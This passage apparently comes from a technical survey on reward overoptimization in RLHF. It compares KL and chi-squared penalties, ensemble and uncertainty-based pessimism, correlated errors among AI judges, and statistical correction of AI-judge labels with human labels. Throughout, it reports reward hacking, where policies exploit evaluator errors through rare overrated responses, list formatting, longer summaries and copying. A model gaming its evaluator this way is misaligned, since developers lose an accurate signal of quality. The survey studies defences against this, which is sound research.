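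However, exploitation can create a heavy tail. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) describes an attack that searches for token sequences a reward model overrates. Under a KL penalty, extreme scores became more common, and the gold reward rose and then collapsed. With a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which weighs large increases in probability more heavily, the gold reward usually rose and then levelled off. So a test on ordinary responses, like Kwa and colleagues' test, may miss tails that appear only once a policy starts to exploit the evaluator.

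A KL penalty can fail even when a judge scores responses from 0 to 9, a range that rules out heavy-tailed scores. Liu and colleagues tried penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with their largest non-reasoning judge, and none of them stopped the policy from exploiting it.

Kwa and colleagues offer an explanation for such failures. They prove that light-tailed errors are harmless if they are independent of true quality, much as in the earlier Gaussian example, but real errors probably depend on quality. In one of their examples, an evaluator scores very good and very bad responses exactly and ordinary ones noisily, with errors that average zero at every level of quality. Strong selection still picks mostly ordinary responses that the evaluator overrated, because errors can lift their scores above those of excellent responses.

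### Limits based on chi-squared divergence

The coverage factor C from Tang and colleagues' bound describes how much an evaluator's average error can grow as the policy moves. Its square is closely related to another measure of distance, chi-squared divergence:

χ²(policy ‖ reference) = Σ p(y)²/q(y) − 1 = C² − 1

Limiting the chi-squared divergence therefore limits the evaluator's error directly, whereas limiting the KL divergence does not. Suppose the reference gives a certain response once in a million times, and a policy gives it 1% of the time but otherwise copies the reference. The KL divergence is 0.08 nats and C is 10. A policy that always picks from the better half of the reference's responses has a higher KL divergence, 0.69 nats, but a lower C, 1.4. In the heavy-tailed example with a threshold of 1,000, the KL divergence is 0.07 nats and the chi-squared divergence is about 25,000.

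*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) builds this measure into DPO. DPO computes a response's implied score as β ln z, where z = p(y)/q(y) is the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. The paper's method, χPO, uses β(z + ln z) instead. At β = 0.1, a response that the policy has made 100 times as likely scores 0.46 points higher under DPO than one whose probability hasn't changed, and 10.4 points higher under χPO. Moving the policy far toward a rare response therefore takes much stronger evidence under χPO.

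One of their examples shows the difference. The reference policy gives a decent response half the time, a bad one nearly half the time, and an excellent one and a terrible one once in 2,000 tries each. A dataset of 1,000 pairs has a 14% chance of containing neither rare response, and the evaluator may then score the terrible response as if it were the excellent one. Suppose it scores the terrible response 1, the decent one 0.5 and the bad one 0. With a KL penalty and β = 0.05, the policy chooses the terrible response 96% of the time. With χPO, it chooses the terrible response 0.5% of the time and the decent one 99%. Raising β to 0.2 largely fixes the KL policy, but that policy still gives the bad response 7% of the time, even though the evaluator scores that response correctly.

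Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on summaries of Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model, using GPT-4o to judge the results. The table gives win rates against a fixed baseline.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting, in the first row, the methods did about equally well. A badly chosen β or too many passes does much less damage with χPO. At the same β, χPO also keeps the policy closer to the reference in KL divergence, so this comparison alone can't separate the benefit of the penalty's shape from that of its strength.

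In theory, χPO competes with any policy whose responses the labelled data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. But reaching the best rate requires a value of β that depends on unknown quantities. The result also assumes that people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can offer the same guarantee for general preferences, which may be circular.

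Other theorists have defended KL penalties. Halving a policy's shortfall usually takes four times as much data. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) shows that with a KL penalty it can take only twice as much, if the reference policy covers the possible responses well. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) reaches the same rate when the data cover only the best policy. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) also treats this weaker coverage as necessary and sufficient.

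These papers measure success by true reward minus the KL penalty, while Huang and colleagues use true reward alone, so the results are compatible. The data requirement can still be very large because it grows with the square of the coverage factor. For rewards between 0 and 1, that factor can reach e^(1/β), or about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

### How good the evaluator has to be

Chi-squared divergence also gives a condition under which a higher score guarantees better responses. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the correlation ρ between the evaluator's scores and the true rewards on the reference policy's responses. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the reference policy, they prove that

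true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [score gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)]

The standardized score equals ρ times the standardized true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has a standard deviation of 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving the policy can change the remainder's average by at most √χ². Subtracting √(1 − ρ²) times this maximum from the score gain and dividing by ρ gives the formula.

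For best-of-n sampling, the chi-squared divergence is n²/(2n − 1) − 1. If the evaluator's scores are Gaussian, we can calculate how high the correlation must be before the formula guarantees any improvement.

| Responses sampled (n) | KL divergence (nats) | √χ² | Score gain | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.03 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 1.77 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 7.0 | 2.51 | 0.93 |
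| 1,000 | 5.9 | 22.3 | 3.24 | 0.99 |

The formula is conservative because it allows for the worst errors consistent with the correlation. In the earlier Gaussian example, more selection always helped, even though the correlation was only 0.71. The formula also stops being useful at larger divergences. At 10 nats, √χ² is at least 148, and even a correlation of 0.99 leaves a possible loss of 21 standard deviations, far more than any realistic score gain.

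In their language model experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues trained against a small reward model and used a larger one to compute gold scores. The reference policy had a gold score of 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16. The best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the standard deviation across the KL runs, which was 0.27. For single responses, the reason to prefer chi-squared penalties is therefore more their tolerance of bad settings than their peak results.

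The choice of how to measure divergence matters more for agents that act over many steps. A standard KL penalty compares the two policies' actions in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less. For single responses, the two comparisons are equivalent. But in a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference in its actions, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. The table shows the true reward in that simulation, in thousands, with the best penalty strength for each method.

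| Penalty | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| On actions | −73.4 | −74.8 |
| On states and actions (occupancy) | −48.9 | −47.6 |

Compared with the reference policy's score of −72.6, penalties on actions brought no improvement, while both occupancy penalties brought a large one. Replacing KL with chi-squared made little difference. The researchers chose the best penalty strengths using the true reward, which developers can't observe in practice. Occupancy measures are also harder to work with, because a separate network has to estimate the divergence during training. Kwa and colleagues point out that a KL limit on occupancy measures also fails when errors are heavy-tailed.

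*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains the policy against the worst reward function that has the assumed correlation with the true one. Across several environments, this gave better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method, which trains against a single fixed evaluator.

These limits are only as good as the reference policy. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider a reference that merely predicts what a trusted policy would do, as a pretrained language model predicts human text. They prove that limiting the KL divergence from such a predictor can't reliably control a sufficiently advanced agent. They consider current systems too weak to fail in exactly this way, but their experiment with a fine-tuned language model suggests that the problem could matter in practice.

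## Using uncertainty to discount or reject silver labels

A divergence budget restrains the policy equally whether the evaluator scores a response correctly or misjudges it. If developers could tell which silver labels are likely to be wrong, they could discount or reject only those. The evaluator's uncertainty can help identify them, but only if developers measure the right kind of uncertainty.

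### Two meanings of a 50 percent prediction

Suppose an evaluator predicts a 50% chance that people prefer response A to response B. The responses might be two equally good jokes, with half of people preferring each. Or they might be two answers to a question about tax law, where nearly everyone who checks them prefers A, but the evaluator wasn't trained on any similar comparisons. Thousands more gold labels would leave the prediction for the jokes at 50% but move the prediction for the tax answers close to 100%. Uncertainty like that about the jokes is called label noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, while the kind that more labels can reduce is called epistemic uncertainty.

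An ensemble's predictions can often distinguish the two cases, though a single evaluator's prediction can't. Like SEA's heads, the ensemble's members tend to disagree only where the gold labels don't determine the answer. Five evaluators might all predict 50% for the jokes, but 95%, 90%, 50%, 10% and 5% for the tax answers, which also averages 50%.

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, uses a standard formula to separate the two kinds of uncertainty in AI judges. For an ensemble it becomes

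H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + epistemic part

where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy of a prediction p. The left-hand side is 0.69 nats for both pairs. For the jokes, each member's entropy is also 0.69, so the epistemic part is zero. For the tax answers, the members' entropies average only 0.35 nats, so about half of the total is epistemic.

### Penalties, halts and shorter rollouts

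Model-based reinforcement learning uses uncertainty estimates in three main ways. The first two come from offline reinforcement learning, where the agent has a fixed set of recorded transitions and cannot collect new ones to correct its dynamics model.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, adapt MBPO to this setting by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

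Here u(s, a) estimates the model's error when the agent takes action a in state s. If u is never smaller than the total variation distance between the predicted and true next-state probabilities, and rewards lie between 0 and r_max, then setting λ = γ r_max / (1 − γ) ensures that a policy's penalized return in the model is never higher than its real return. For γ = 0.9 and r_max = 1, λ is 9, so each percentage point of estimated transition error lowers the reward by 0.09.

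It follows that the trained policy π̂ satisfies

η(π̂) ≥ η(π) − 2λ ε_u(π)

for every other policy π, where η is the real return and ε_u(π) is the discounted sum of the uncertainties that π meets in the model. To see why, start with π̂'s real return, which is at least its penalized return. That is at least π's penalized return, because training maximized this quantity. The model can underestimate π's real return by at most λ ε_u(π), and the penalty subtracts the same amount again. The policy that collected the data mostly meets situations the model knows well, so π̂ should do at least about as well as that policy.

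In practice, no available error estimate is guaranteed to be large enough. MOPO uses the largest standard deviation that any member of its ensemble predicts for the next state and reward. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that this estimates noise, and that only later work tried disagreement between members instead. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) penalizes epistemic uncertainty and applies the method to real robots.

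Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, replace the gradual penalty with a hard limit. They train four dynamics models and measure the largest distance between any two predictions of the next state:

disc(s, a) = max over i, j of ‖f_i(s, a) − f_j(s, a)‖

If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the simulated agent enters an artificial state called HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step. With κ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the discounted return from HALT is −10.

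In the MOReL experiments, training in a learned model without the HALT safeguard often worked at first, but on three of four locomotion tasks performance could fall sharply after a few hundred updates. With HALT, performance improved almost steadily, and the return in the model never greatly exceeded the return in the real environment. MOReL averaged 64 points on the D4RL benchmark, where 100 is expert performance, against 37 for MOPO. This comparison doesn't settle whether a hard limit is better than a gradual penalty, because the two methods also differ in their training algorithms and in how they measure uncertainty. In principle, a gradual penalty has the advantage of letting the agent pass briefly through an uncertain region on its way to a good outcome.

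The third use applies when the agent can still collect real data. Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, keep MBPO's branched rollouts but let each one have its own length. At every imagined step, they compute u(s, a), the average distance between the ensemble members' predictions. The rollout continues only while

u(s, a) < κ, with κ = ξ × (û₁ + … + û_K) / K

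Here κ is a threshold, unrelated to MOReL's penalty. û_k is the 95th percentile of the first-step uncertainties in round k of rollouts, and K is the number of rounds so far. If û_k was 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 in three rounds, κ is 0.6 for ξ = 1 and 0.3 for ξ = 0.5. No rollout lasts more than 10 steps.

On most of the locomotion tasks tested, this method learned substantially faster than MBPO and often finished with better performance than SAC, which uses no model. Part of the gain came from a better way of exploring the real environment. A high ξ led to model exploitation, as expected, but a very low ξ also made training unstable. The researchers suspect that the critic overfitted because the strict threshold left too narrow a range of imagined data.

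Penalties and halts train the policy to avoid uncertain regions. Shortening a rollout only leaves out imagined data about those regions, so the agent can still visit them in the real environment and collect data that improve the model.

### One pair scored by five evaluators

For single responses, the next state is known and only the reward is uncertain. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three ways of combining the scores R₁ to R_k from an ensemble of k reward models:

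- **Mean:** (R₁ + … + R_k) / k
- **Worst case:** the lowest of the k scores
- **Variance penalty:** mean − λ × variance of the k scores

Suppose five evaluators give response A the scores 4, 4, 3, 3 and −1, and response B the scores 2, 2, 1, 2 and 1. The variance is 3.44 for A and 0.24 for B.

Developers can also leave the scores unchanged and drop or down-weight the pair. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, test several such filters for AI judges, including one that keeps a pair only if at least 75% of the judges agree. A simple way to down-weight a pair is to multiply its training loss by 1 / (1 + v), where v is the variance of the score gap between A and B. The five gaps are 2, 2, 2, 1 and −2, so v is 2.4.

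| Rule | Response A | Response B | Silver label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.6 | 1.6 | A wins |
| Worst case | −1 | 1 | B wins |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.48 | B wins |
| Keep if 75% agree | 4 votes | 1 vote | A wins |
| Keep if all agree | 4 votes | 1 vote | Pair dropped |
| Down-weight by gap variance | 4 votes | 1 vote | A wins, at weight 0.29 |

One dissenting evaluator is enough to reverse the label under two of the rules. The label should change only if that evaluator has detected a real flaw rather than made a mistake, and the scores alone don't show which it did. The variance penalty corresponds to the one in MOPO, while dropping the pair is more like ending a rollout, because the policy learns nothing from that pair.

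The worst-case and variance rules also require the evaluators' scores to share a zero point, which Bradley and Terry's formula doesn't provide. Adding 4 to both of the fifth evaluator's scores changes none of its predictions, but the lowest scores are then 3 for A and 1 for B, so A wins under the worst-case rule. A also wins under the variance penalty. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevent this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a loss term that pulls the sum of each pair's two scores toward zero. Rules based on votes or score gaps don't need a shared zero point.

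Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three ways of combining scores from one formula:

pessimistic reward = −β ln [average of e^(−R/β)]

In this formulation, an imagined adversary can make low rewards more probable than the ensemble suggests, but incurs a penalty of β for every nat of KL divergence this takes. The resulting reward estimate ranges from the worst case when β is very small to the mean when β is very large. If the uncertainty is Gaussian, the estimate is exactly the mean minus variance/(2β). Hahami and colleagues set this β equal to the strength of the policy's KL penalty, so λ, the weight on the variance, becomes 1/(2β) and needs no separate tuning. A weaker KL penalty therefore makes the reward more pessimistic, which makes sense because the policy then follows small score differences more closely.

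The Gaussian version can penalize responses far too heavily when β is small. With β = 0.1, λ is 5, and response A's penalized score is −14.6, although no evaluator scored it below −1. The full formula gives −0.84. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five members, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71%. They still recommend the Gaussian version as the default for small ensembles, because the finer details of the distribution are even harder to estimate.

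### What reward ensembles achieve

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in a simulation like that of Gao and colleagues. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the gold labels in place of people, and the policy had 1.4 billion parameters. They trained ensembles of five smaller reward models on labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. The members of each ensemble differed only in their random seeds. In half of the experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

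With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 responses, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models ended with a gold score about 30% above the average for single evaluators, and about 75% above it when labels were noisy. These figures are from the end of the run, so they include the damage that overoptimization had done to policies with single evaluators. The worst-case and variance rules showed no overoptimization, but the mean rule did when labels were noisy.

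In reinforcement learning, the two pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it with almost no loss in gold score. With a single evaluator, preventing it required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the gold score. Disagreement within the ensemble helps explain the difference. With noisy labels, this disagreement grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximized the ensemble's mean, but only about 20% under the variance penalty, so the variance penalty kept the policy away from responses on which the evaluators disagreed.

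Disagreement was also much higher from the start when labels were noisy. Noise differs from epistemic uncertainty, but a noisy label carries less information, so the evaluators disagree more given the same number of labels.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with evaluators trained on real human preferences for summaries and for an assistant's replies, and on factuality labels for a third task. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model. Coste and colleagues used the second kind, which takes less compute.

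On ordinary test data, all 25 evaluators of a given size were about equally accurate. But when they selected the best of 16 responses, two evaluators with different pretraining chose different winners more than half the time. For summaries, with the largest evaluators and best-of-n sampling, the win rates against the starting policy were:

| Evaluator | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
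| Five members, same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five members, different pretraining | 90.0% |

The researchers scored these wins with a larger reward model trained on the same human preferences, which may have shared some of the evaluators' errors. When they used a separate language model, PaLM 2, as the judge, ensembles still did better, but the results showed more exploitation in reinforcement learning. Taking the mean usually performed at or near the top, and taking the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. Most of the benefit in these experiments therefore came from averaging diverse evaluators, and pessimism added little.

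### Errors that all evaluators share

An ensemble can detect an error only if its members disagree about it. If all five evaluators in the earlier example overrated response A by another 2 points, the variance of its scores would stay at 3.44, while the mean and lowest scores would each rise by 2.

Eisenstein and colleagues found this pattern even in ensembles whose members had different pretraining. About 8% of the assistant replies in the preference data were lists, compared with about half of the policy's replies after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original text. On the factuality task, the policy learned to write short summaries with few numbers, which gave it fewer chances to make errors. They explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but can underestimate it far from the training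 data, where all members may extrapolate the same way.

Using judges from different companies doesn't solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues measured how strongly judges' errors correlate on comparisons with trusted labels. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much independent evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

uncorrelated judges. Ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth fewer than five. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91 to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 judges.

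Adding five weaker open-weight judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. A vote by only the three most accurate judges did better, at 93.3%. More independent evidence doesn't make up for less accurate judges, so the effective number doesn't predict how accurate a vote will be.

The best filter for silver labels also depends on which judges share errors. If most judges do, developers can give less weight to agreement between judges whose errors correlate. If the shared errors are concentrated in a small group, developers can rank pairs by their support from judges outside that group. Hossain and colleagues found no fixed rule that worked best in both cases, and they recommend using a small set of trusted labels to choose one. On each of eight factuality datasets, this procedure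 selected a plain majority vote.

Training a judge on human labels can improve accuracy more than adding votes. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of people's preferences about advertising in AI responses, one 8-billion-parameter judge trained on human preferences was more accurate than a majority vote of eight judges without that training.

### Measuring unfamiliarity directly

Because ensembles can agree on responses far from their training data, some newer methods measure that distance directly. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) represents each response by the reward model's internal features and lowers the response's reward if those features are unusual compared with those of responses from the fine-tuned starting model.

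In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to reproduce a reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network's error is small on familiar responses and tends to be larger on unfamiliar ones. They subtract a multiple of this error from the reward and select the response with the highest result from up to 512 candidates. The true reward comes from an answer key rather than from a large model standing in for people. The table shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter language model with 512 responses per problem.

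| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three benchmarks, although its network was trained only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But on the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar response worked best. The penalty partly detects format. In one example, it moved a long, wrong answer without the required final line from first place to 996th out of 1,000. Familiarity is a useful guide when correct answers look alike, but it is much less clear that it would help developers find an unusually good essay.

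Pessimism can also be part of the policy's loss. χPO, described in the previous section, does this but assumes that the labelled responses came from the reference policy. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) develops pessimistic versions of DPO without that assumption, so they suit preference datasets collected from many different models.

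### Calibration of AI judges

Lail's experiments suggest that developers shouldn't take an AI judge's stated confidence at face value, even though it would be the easiest uncertainty estimate to get. A GPT-5.6 model predicted the results of rolling 500 three-sided dice from written descriptions. When it had no information about a die, its stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100. When the description said only that the die was weighted, its confidence fell below 1, although its errors were about the same size. On a language task with 100 human labels per item, its stated confidence again averaged above 90, but its predictions of how the labels would split were off by three times as much as sampling error could explain.

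Developers can do better by fitting the judge's scores to human choices. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) converts the gap between a judge's two scores into a probability that people would pick the same winner. To check these probabilities, it sorts the comparisons into ten groups by predicted probability and compares each group's average with how often people actually agreed with the judge. The predicted and actual rates were close on votes from the chatbot comparison site LMArena, and for five of the seven judges tested on a second collection, ComparIA.

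Calibration describes averages over many comparisons, so it doesn't guarantee that the probabilities identify the bad labels. A judge that is right 70% of the time and always gives 70% as its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which pairs to drop. A judge that is calibrated on one policy's responses may also be miscalibrated on the next policy's.

Calibration also doesn't necessarily improve the choice between responses. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5.2's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the reference scores across all prompts, but only 0.70 among responses to the same prompt. Selecting the response it scored highest achieved 69% of the improvement that perfect selection would bring. Rescaling the scores without changing their order couldn't help, because the same response would still score highest.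 For preference training, developers should therefore check a judge on responses to the same prompt.

### When pessimism blocks good responses

The main objection to all these methods is that a response can be unfamiliar because it is better than anything in the training data. Kidambi and colleagues acknowledge that MOReL may mark a region as unknown even though the model is accurate there, because it cannot guarantee that accuracy. Yu, Wu and Block similarly object that limits on the whole distribution of responses restrict good and bad unfamiliar responses equally. They argue that penalising each response for its own uncertainty is less restrictive, although their penalty still favours familiar formats.

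A policy trained with pessimism can still go beyond its data. In one of MOPO's tests, the recorded data showed a simulated cheetah learning to run, and the new task was to jump as high as possible while running. The best recorded run would have scored 1,809 on this task. MOPO reached 4,017, and MBPO, which has no penalty, reached 2,971. The dynamics model generalized well enough to predict some new movements, and the penalty discouraged those it couldn't predict.

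MOPO did much worse on less varied data. On recordings of a two-legged walker controlled by one partly trained policy, it scored 18, while a method that stays close to the recorded behaviour scored 81. Pessimism is therefore more useful when the gold labels cover a wide enough range of responses for the evaluator to generalize to new ones.

Penalizing uncertainty can make a policy reject the better answer. Suppose an evaluator correctly scores an original answer at 5 and an ordinary one at 3, but its score could be off by up to 3 points for the original answer and 0.5 for the ordinary one. Subtracting these possible errors leaves 2 for the original answer and 2.5 for the ordinary one, so a pessimistic policy chooses the ordinary answer and loses 2 points of true reward. By the same argument as for MOPO, the loss can't exceed twice the uncertainty about the better answer, which is 6 points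 here. If gold labels on similar answers reduce that uncertainty to 1 point, the original answer's penalized score rises to 4 and the policy chooses it.

This remedy works only for epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. If the penalty also covers noise, the policy will avoid jokes, opinions and other responses on which people disagree, however many gold labels are collected. Where the penalty does measure epistemic uncertainty, the responses it blocks can be good candidates for the next gold labels.

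## Combining gold and silver labels and correcting their bias

A few hundred gold labels can reveal an error that all members of an ensemble share, which comparing the members would miss. The gold labels show how often a judge departs from people's preferences and in which direction, so developers can correct the judge's verdicts on average, even if they can't tell which individual silver labels are wrong.

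### Why noise averages out and bias doesn't

REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms, uses the rewards from K rollouts to estimate how to change the policy's parameters. Timor and colleagues work out how errors in those rewards affect the estimate. Suppose the errors average zero and every reward gets a fresh one. Their Theorem 2 states that the estimate is then still correct on average. The errors only add to its variance, by at most

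σ² H W² / [K (1 − γ)²]

where σ² is the variance of the errors, H is the number of steps in a rollout, and W² measures how strongly the policy's log-probabilities respond to its parameters. For single responses, H is 1 and γ can be 0, so the extra variance is at most σ²W²/K. Ten times as many responses reduce this limit to a tenth.

Proposition 2 deals with systematic errors. Let B be the average total error in the policy's rewards, with later steps discounted as usual. The mean squared error of the estimate is then

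(variance of the estimate from one rollout) / K + ‖∇B‖²

where ∇B describes how B changes with the policy's parameters. The second term doesn't depend on K. If the variance is 100 and ‖∇B‖² is 1, then 100 rollouts give a mean squared error of 2, and 10,000 rollouts give 1.01. No number of rollouts brings it below 1.

∇B is zero if the judge scores every response one point too high, but not if it adds a point for every 100 words, because the policy can then raise B by writing longer responses.

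Noise can also turn into bias. An annotator's random mistake is noise when it happens, but a reward model trained on it will give the same response the same wrong score every time. Theorem 2 therefore applies to fresh labels collected during training, not to the errors of a frozen evaluator.

Timor and colleagues also compare cheap, noisy labels with expensive, accurate ones. For a fixed budget, their bound on the extra variance is lowest for labels with the smallest product of cost and noise variance. Averaging three independent annotators triples the cost and cuts the variance to a third, so the product stays the same. At the helpfulness prices that Banerjee and colleagues estimated, a silver label is better value by this measure unless its noise variance is at least 130 times that of a human label. The main reason to pay for gold labels is therefore the bias in silver labels, rather than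 their noise.

### Correcting a judge's win rate

Suppose developers want to know how often people prefer a new policy's responses to the old one's. An AI judge compares 20,000 pairs of responses and picks the new policy's in 60% of them. The developers draw another 500 pairs at random and have both the judge and people label them. On these, the judge picks the new policy's response 61% of the time and people pick it 55% of the time. The judge and people agree on 80% of the 500 pairs.

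On the 500 pairs, the judge overstates the win rate by 6 points. Subtracting this from the large sample gives 54%. In general,

corrected estimate = average silver label + average of (gold label − silver label) on pairs with both

where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. Simply pooling the 500 human labels with the 20,000 silver ones would give 59.9%, because the silver labels outnumber the human ones 40 to 1.

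The correction removes the bias, but it saves fewer gold labels than one might hope. For each of the 500 pairs, gold minus silver is −1, 0 or 1. The judge alone picks the new policy in 13% of pairs and people alone pick it in 7%, so the variance of this difference is 0.20 − 0.06², or 0.196. The variance of the corrected estimate is

0.196/500 + 0.24/20,000 = 0.000405

which is a standard error of 2.0 percentage points. The 500 human labels on their own have a variance of 0.2475/500 and a standard error of 2.2 points. Matching the corrected estimate would take about 610 human labels, so the 20,000 silver labels are worth about 110 gold ones.

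Developers can do better by giving the judge less weight:

estimate = gold average + λ × (silver average on the 20,000 pairs − silver average on the 500 pairs)

Setting λ = 1 gives the estimate above, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's labels. Any fixed λ gives the right answer on average, because the two silver averages differ only by chance. The best λ is the covariance between gold and silver labels divided by the variance of the silver labels, with a small adjustment for sample size. Here it is 0.1445 / (0.238 × 1.025), or 0.59. The estimate becomes 54.4%, which is as precise as an estimate from about 765 gold labels.

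The benefit depends heavily on how often the judge agrees with people. The table keeps everything else in the example the same.

| Agreement with people | Best λ | Equivalent gold labels, λ = 1 | Equivalent gold labels, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.39 | 410 | 585 |
| 80% | 0.59 | 610 | 765 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 1,210 | 1,340 |

At 70% agreement, the full correction is less precise than the 500 gold labels alone, because it adds the judge's noise to the annotators' noise. At 80% agreement, even an unlimited number of silver labels would raise the equivalent number of gold labels only from 765 to 775, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 500 gold-labeled pairs.

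Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024) that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can cut the number of gold labels needed by more than half. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a judge is right about 90% of those answers. A judge that approved every answer would be just as accurate but would provide no information. In the best case, the judge catches every wrong answer and its only errors are rejections of right ones. Using the judge with 500 gold labels then gives an estimate as precise as 900 gold labels would give alone. The win-rate example doesn't meet the theorem's condition, so the savings in the last row of the table can exceed a factor of two. Developers of the strongest models are more likely to face the limit, because they may have no better model to use as a judge.

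The correction also requires the 500 pairs to be a random sample. If developers send people mostly difficult pairs, the judge will look worse than it is. They can correct for this by dividing each pair's difference by the probability of selecting that pair, provided every pair could have been selected.

### Applying the correction to training

A correct win rate doesn't tell the policy which responses to prefer. For training, developers can apply the same correction to the loss:

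corrected loss = average loss with silver labels + average of (loss with gold label − loss with silver label) on pairs with both

Two papers from February 2026 build versions of DPO on this formula. *DeDPO* applies it to image generators. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models and relates the method to prediction-powered inference, the statistical approach behind the win-rate example.

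For DPO, the second term is simple. Let g be the policy's implied score gap between the response the judge picked and the other one. If people agree with the judge, the two losses are equal and the term is zero. If people disagree, it is

−ln σ(−g) + ln σ(g) = g

Minimizing this term lowers the score of the judge's pick relative to the other response. The gradient of an ordinary DPO loss with respect to the score difference keeps shrinking once the policy ranks a pair correctly, but the gradient of this term is constant.

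That can cause trouble when gold labels are scarce. With 1,250 gold labels among 5,000 pairs, each difference counts four times as much as a silver label. On a pair that the judge got wrong, the combined loss is −ln σ(g) + 4g, which falls without limit as g becomes more negative. A policy that memorizes individual pairs could therefore keep lowering the loss by moving further from the reference. Silver labels on similar pairs limit this movement, but less effectively as the gold share falls. At a gold share of 1%, each difference counts 100 times as much as a silver label, so a careless annotator can do a lot of damage.

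The judge also mustn't have trained on the gold pairs used for the correction. A judge that has memorized those labels will reproduce them, so the differences between its labels and the gold ones will be zero even if it is often wrong elsewhere. *DeDPO* notes that self-training, in which the policy supplies its own silver labels, breaks this rule. Developers can avoid the problem by training the judge on one part of the gold labels and correcting it with the other.

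If the rule and some technical conditions hold, the paper's Theorem 1 bounds the policy's squared error by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as the number of pairs grows, and the second is proportional to the fourth power of the judge's error, so halving that error cuts the second term to a sixteenth. A judge can therefore learn fairly slowly without slowing the policy's learning, although the theorem doesn't show how large either term is in practice.

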